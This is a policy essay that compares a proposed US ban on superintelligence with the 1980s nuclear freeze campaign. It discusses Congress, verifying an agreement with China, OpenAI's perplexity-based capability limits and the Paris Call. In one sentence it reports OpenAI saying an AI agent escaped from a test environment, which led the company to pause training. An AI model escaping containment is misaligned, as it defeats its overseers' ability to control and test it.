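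Some people who study nuclear risk would rather drop the comparison between AI and a nuclear attack. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, warns that the comparison encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments. This is a fair warning about tone, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI will arrive slowly enough for partial measures to work.

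### What changes when a company owns the weapon

The nuclear freeze would have covered the government's own arsenal, and it needed Soviet consent. Private companies build most advanced AI, and Congress can restrict them without asking the president to negotiate with another country. The explanation that the freeze failed because it needed a treaty therefore applies less to a superintelligence ban, which could become binding American law if Congress passed it and the president signed it.

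States also have more power over AI than they had over nuclear weapons, about which they could only write letters. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans. Congress could override such laws, but unlike the freeze referendums, they place legal requirements on developers.

Private ownership also deprives opponents of superintelligence of the tool that worked best against nuclear weapons, which was refusing the Pentagon money. In December 1982, both houses of Congress held up money to manufacture the MX missile. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) write that no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation before, and they credit the freeze movement with stimulating the revolt. It came five months before the House passed its freeze resolution. The money was only delayed, but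 opponents had won by withholding something Reagan needed.

AI companies raise their own money, so they can keep building if Congress does nothing. Supporters of a ban therefore need a majority to pass it and cannot win by blocking legislation. They could attach a ban to a spending bill that the president wants, as Hatfield did with nuclear tests in 1992. But they would need a majority like his, which he got after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

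Supporters of a superintelligence ban also lack the budget argument that helped the freeze and the opponents of the MX. A ban would save the Treasury little and could cost it a great deal in tax revenue. Lovely himself describes AI as a project bigger than the Manhattan and Apollo programs, with a correspondingly large revenue boom. Missile makers profited from Reagan's buildup, but their customers were governments. A ban would let people keep their existing AI products, but investors have funded much of the industry in the hope of something far more powerful.

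### China and the limits of inspection

A domestic ban cannot stop a Chinese company, so anyone who fears superintelligence wherever it is built eventually needs an international agreement. That agreement would face the same difficulties the freeze did.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against attempting a pause. Its main evidence is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It says five countries had them when the treaty took effect and four more have acquired them since. It credits mainly American promises of protection for keeping other countries from acquiring them, and says Washington has no comparable promise to make about AI. It calls the bill to stop new data centers unilateral disarmament, the charge opponents often made against the freeze.

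The count is a little off, because most historians think Israel had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Nine countries have them today. Governments slowed the spread of a dangerous technology for a long time, whether mainly through the treaty or through American power.

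The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring for a ban on superintelligence. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it might not survive one violator of an AI treaty. The treaty would then have to work much better than the nuclear one.

Like a freeze, a ban would be hard to verify because much of the work happens indoors. Large data centers and their electricity use are fairly easy to find, but inspectors would struggle to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial work inside one. Better training methods can leave no physical trace.

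This also makes it hard to copy the ban on anti-satellite tests, since each country could watch for the other's tests. Congress could similarly write an AI pause that lasted only as long as China also held back, but American officials would need a way to know whether China was doing so. Until they have one, a president who suspects China of cheating can easily use the condition as an excuse to end the pause.

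### The president, the voters and the people inside the companies

Whether the government in power wanted the measure best explained the outcomes of the earlier cases. Trump doesn't want a ban, and he can veto one until January 2029. But his position on AI is not entirely fixed. According to the Free Beacon, he moved during the summer of 2026 from leaving the companies alone to limiting the release of their most advanced models, because of what those models could do in cyberattacks. Reagan also gave ground under pressure, in his tone and in his opening offer at START, but he kept building the weapons he wanted. Similarly, the government could supervise AI releases more closely without limiting what companies may develop.

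The electoral test is also unfinished. The progressive groups that Gold reported had warned candidates have a counterpart on the right. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the platform of Humans First, which wants stronger guardrails and calls its program "America First AI Policy". An issue has better prospects with organizers in both parties than in only one. But the two sides want different things, and the conservative platform's measures would mainly slow down foreigners.

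How many people would change their vote over the issue matters more, and few seem to have done so over the freeze. Local pressure on members of Congress worked better against the MX missile. Irreplaceable hopes to apply the same kind of pressure in 2029, with hundreds of angry people at every town hall held by a member who sides with the AI companies, but it hasn't yet shown that it can.

The lack of an agreed definition is a bigger handicap for a superintelligence ban than it was for the freeze. In 1983 a member of Congress could point to the MX missile and vote on whether to buy it, but nobody can point to a superintelligence. The Statement and the bill define the term to cover quite different systems, and Trump now uses it for AI in general. Opponents of the freeze could write a rival text only by reversing the order of the halt and the reductions. Opponents of a ban could support one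 in principle but define superintelligence so that no company was close to building it.

The campaign has an advantage that Forsberg lacked, because some of the people building AI want to slow it down, while the companies that built missiles did not ask the government to slow them down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Leo Gao, a researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, said he thought AI might kill everyone. AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Free Beacon says thousands signed it, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 staff behind a July appeal that appears to be the same one.

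Such people are hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to technology, and they can tell Congress what is going on inside the laboratories. But the letter asks for tools to slow down with, which is well short of a ban. And some campaigners would rather not have the executives as allies. When company leaders began calling for a pause, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's suspicion is reasonable, because an executive who says AI is dangerous and must slow down is also well placed to propose how, and by how much.

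### OpenAI's limits and the Paris Call

OpenAI did so on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

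The laboratories would need a common way to measure ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki wanted to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Its perplexity is

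(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one eighth would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be a score that no model may go below.

A model's score at predicting ordinary text is easy to compute, whereas the definitions in the Sanders-Casar bill are hard to measure. But companies also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model much more capable without improving that score. A company could therefore stay at the limit while its models kept advancing. The laboratories would also have to test every model on the same passages and keep those passages out of the training data.

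Constantin points out that the proposal has no first limit, no one to check compliance, and no penalty. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". OpenAI also writes in its post that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, puts building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals.

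The Paris Call is the other candidate for a substitute. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine governments and nine companies as signing it on November 9, including those of France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. Its firmest promise is that developers will build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training. Developers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. This second promise requires nothing until an authority sets a standard, much like the freeze resolution's rule on verification. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth.

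The substitute that beat the freeze in August 1982 used the word "freeze" but let every American weapons program continue. The table compares it with the two proposals of November 2026.

| | Broomfield's substitute, 1982 | OpenAI's limits | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shares with the activists' demand | A freeze, but after reductions | Limits on superintelligence | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing |
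| What it would halt at once | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who would check | Negotiators would decide | Nobody named | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| Who has to act next | Moscow | Other laboratories | National authorities |

On this evidence, both proposals could give members of Congress a way to justify voting against a ban, as Broomfield's text did with the freeze. A member could say that the companies had already accepted limits and that governments were working on standards.

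The two cases also differ. Broomfield offered advice to a president who was already following it, while an AI company can stop its own work whenever it chooses. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this put it at some disadvantage to its competitors. The Paris Call's plans for shared testing methods, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help anyone who later had to enforce a binding limit. The 1963 test ban bound the governments that signed it, even though it did less than activists wanted.

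The proposals would look much more like real steps if OpenAI named a score, let an outsider measure it, and then held back a model that exceeded it. A company can do all this without a law. If OpenAI hasn't named a score within a year, Downes was probably right.

### Two books and what they asked for

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell warned that humanity might go extinct but left it to others to work out how to prevent it. A senator who agreed with everything in the book would not have learned from it which bill to support.

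Yudkowsky and Soares left a smaller gap between warning and policy than Schell did, since their book proposes a limit on chips and their colleagues have drafted a treaty. The Sanders-Casar bill also matches their warning much more closely than the freeze matched Schell's, because it would ban superintelligence itself, while the freeze would have left existing warheads in place.

A superintelligence ban may be about as difficult politically as the freeze was. Governments around the world would have to accept a treaty with inspections and limits on research. An American ban alone would not satisfy the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which applies to any builder in any country. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote in September that the companies' race to build a dangerous machine could "easily be solved", but it is hard to find support for this in the history of arms control.

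A frightening book can also help people whose remedy its author would hate. *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* (Wieseltier 1985), an essay on Reagan's plans for missile defense, begins, "Ronald Reagan owes Jonathan Schell an apology." Reagan had by then adopted the language of a world without nuclear weapons and used it to promote missile defense, which the freeze movement detested. Wieseltier thought the program could not achieve its aim, because a perfect defense was impossible and an imperfect one would not save the population. Altman now says that people could lose control of the future to AI, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but he concludes that OpenAI should keep building AI, within limits.

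A detailed remedy gives some protection against this because it lets readers compare what two proposals would stop. The draft treaty specifies the largest permitted training run, while OpenAI has not yet said where its first limit would be.

### Five conditional predictions

One failed campaign cannot support precise forecasts, and AI is changing much faster than missiles did. Each prediction below applies only if its conditions hold, and people would notice if it turned out wrong.

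1. **If Trump goes on opposing a ban, no law banning or pausing the development of superintelligence will take effect before he leaves office in January 2029.** The freeze never came near two thirds of the Senate, and the AI campaign has much less support in Congress so far. An override, or a signature from Trump after some disaster, would prove this wrong. It would also be strong evidence that AI politics does not resemble the politics of the freeze.

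2. **If either house votes to stop superintelligence, the first text to pass will be nonbinding.** It might be a resolution calling for talks with China, or a "sense of Congress" clause in a larger bill. The prediction fails if either house passes an enforceable ban or pause first. That is possible, because a statute can reach AI companies without a treaty and the sponsors have started with a binding bill.

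3. **If Congress enacts binding limits, it will restrict chips, federal money or a particular dangerous ability before it bans superintelligence in general.** Congress capped the MX and stopped one kind of anti-satellite test long after it had refused a freeze. The annual defense and spending laws are the likeliest vehicles. A general ban that became law before any of these narrower limits would count against the prediction. Campaigners should be careful about claiming such limits as victories, since a law that keeps chips from China can leave American companies free to go faster.

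4. **If a ban reaches the floor of the House or Senate, its opponents will offer a substitute built on the companies' own limits or on international standards, and the substitute will get more votes than the ban.** The sign of failure would be opponents who simply vote no, or a substitute that runs behind the ban. Either would suggest that voters had learned to tell the two apart, or that members no longer felt they needed cover.

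5. **If Washington and Beijing both come to want an agreement, their first binding one will cover things that inspectors can count, such as chips and large data centers, and will leave most research alone.** The 1963 treaty banned the tests that were easiest to detect and allowed the rest to continue underground. A first agreement that directly restricted research, with inspections that worked, would refute this. It would also remove one of the main reasons for doubting that a ban on superintelligence could last.
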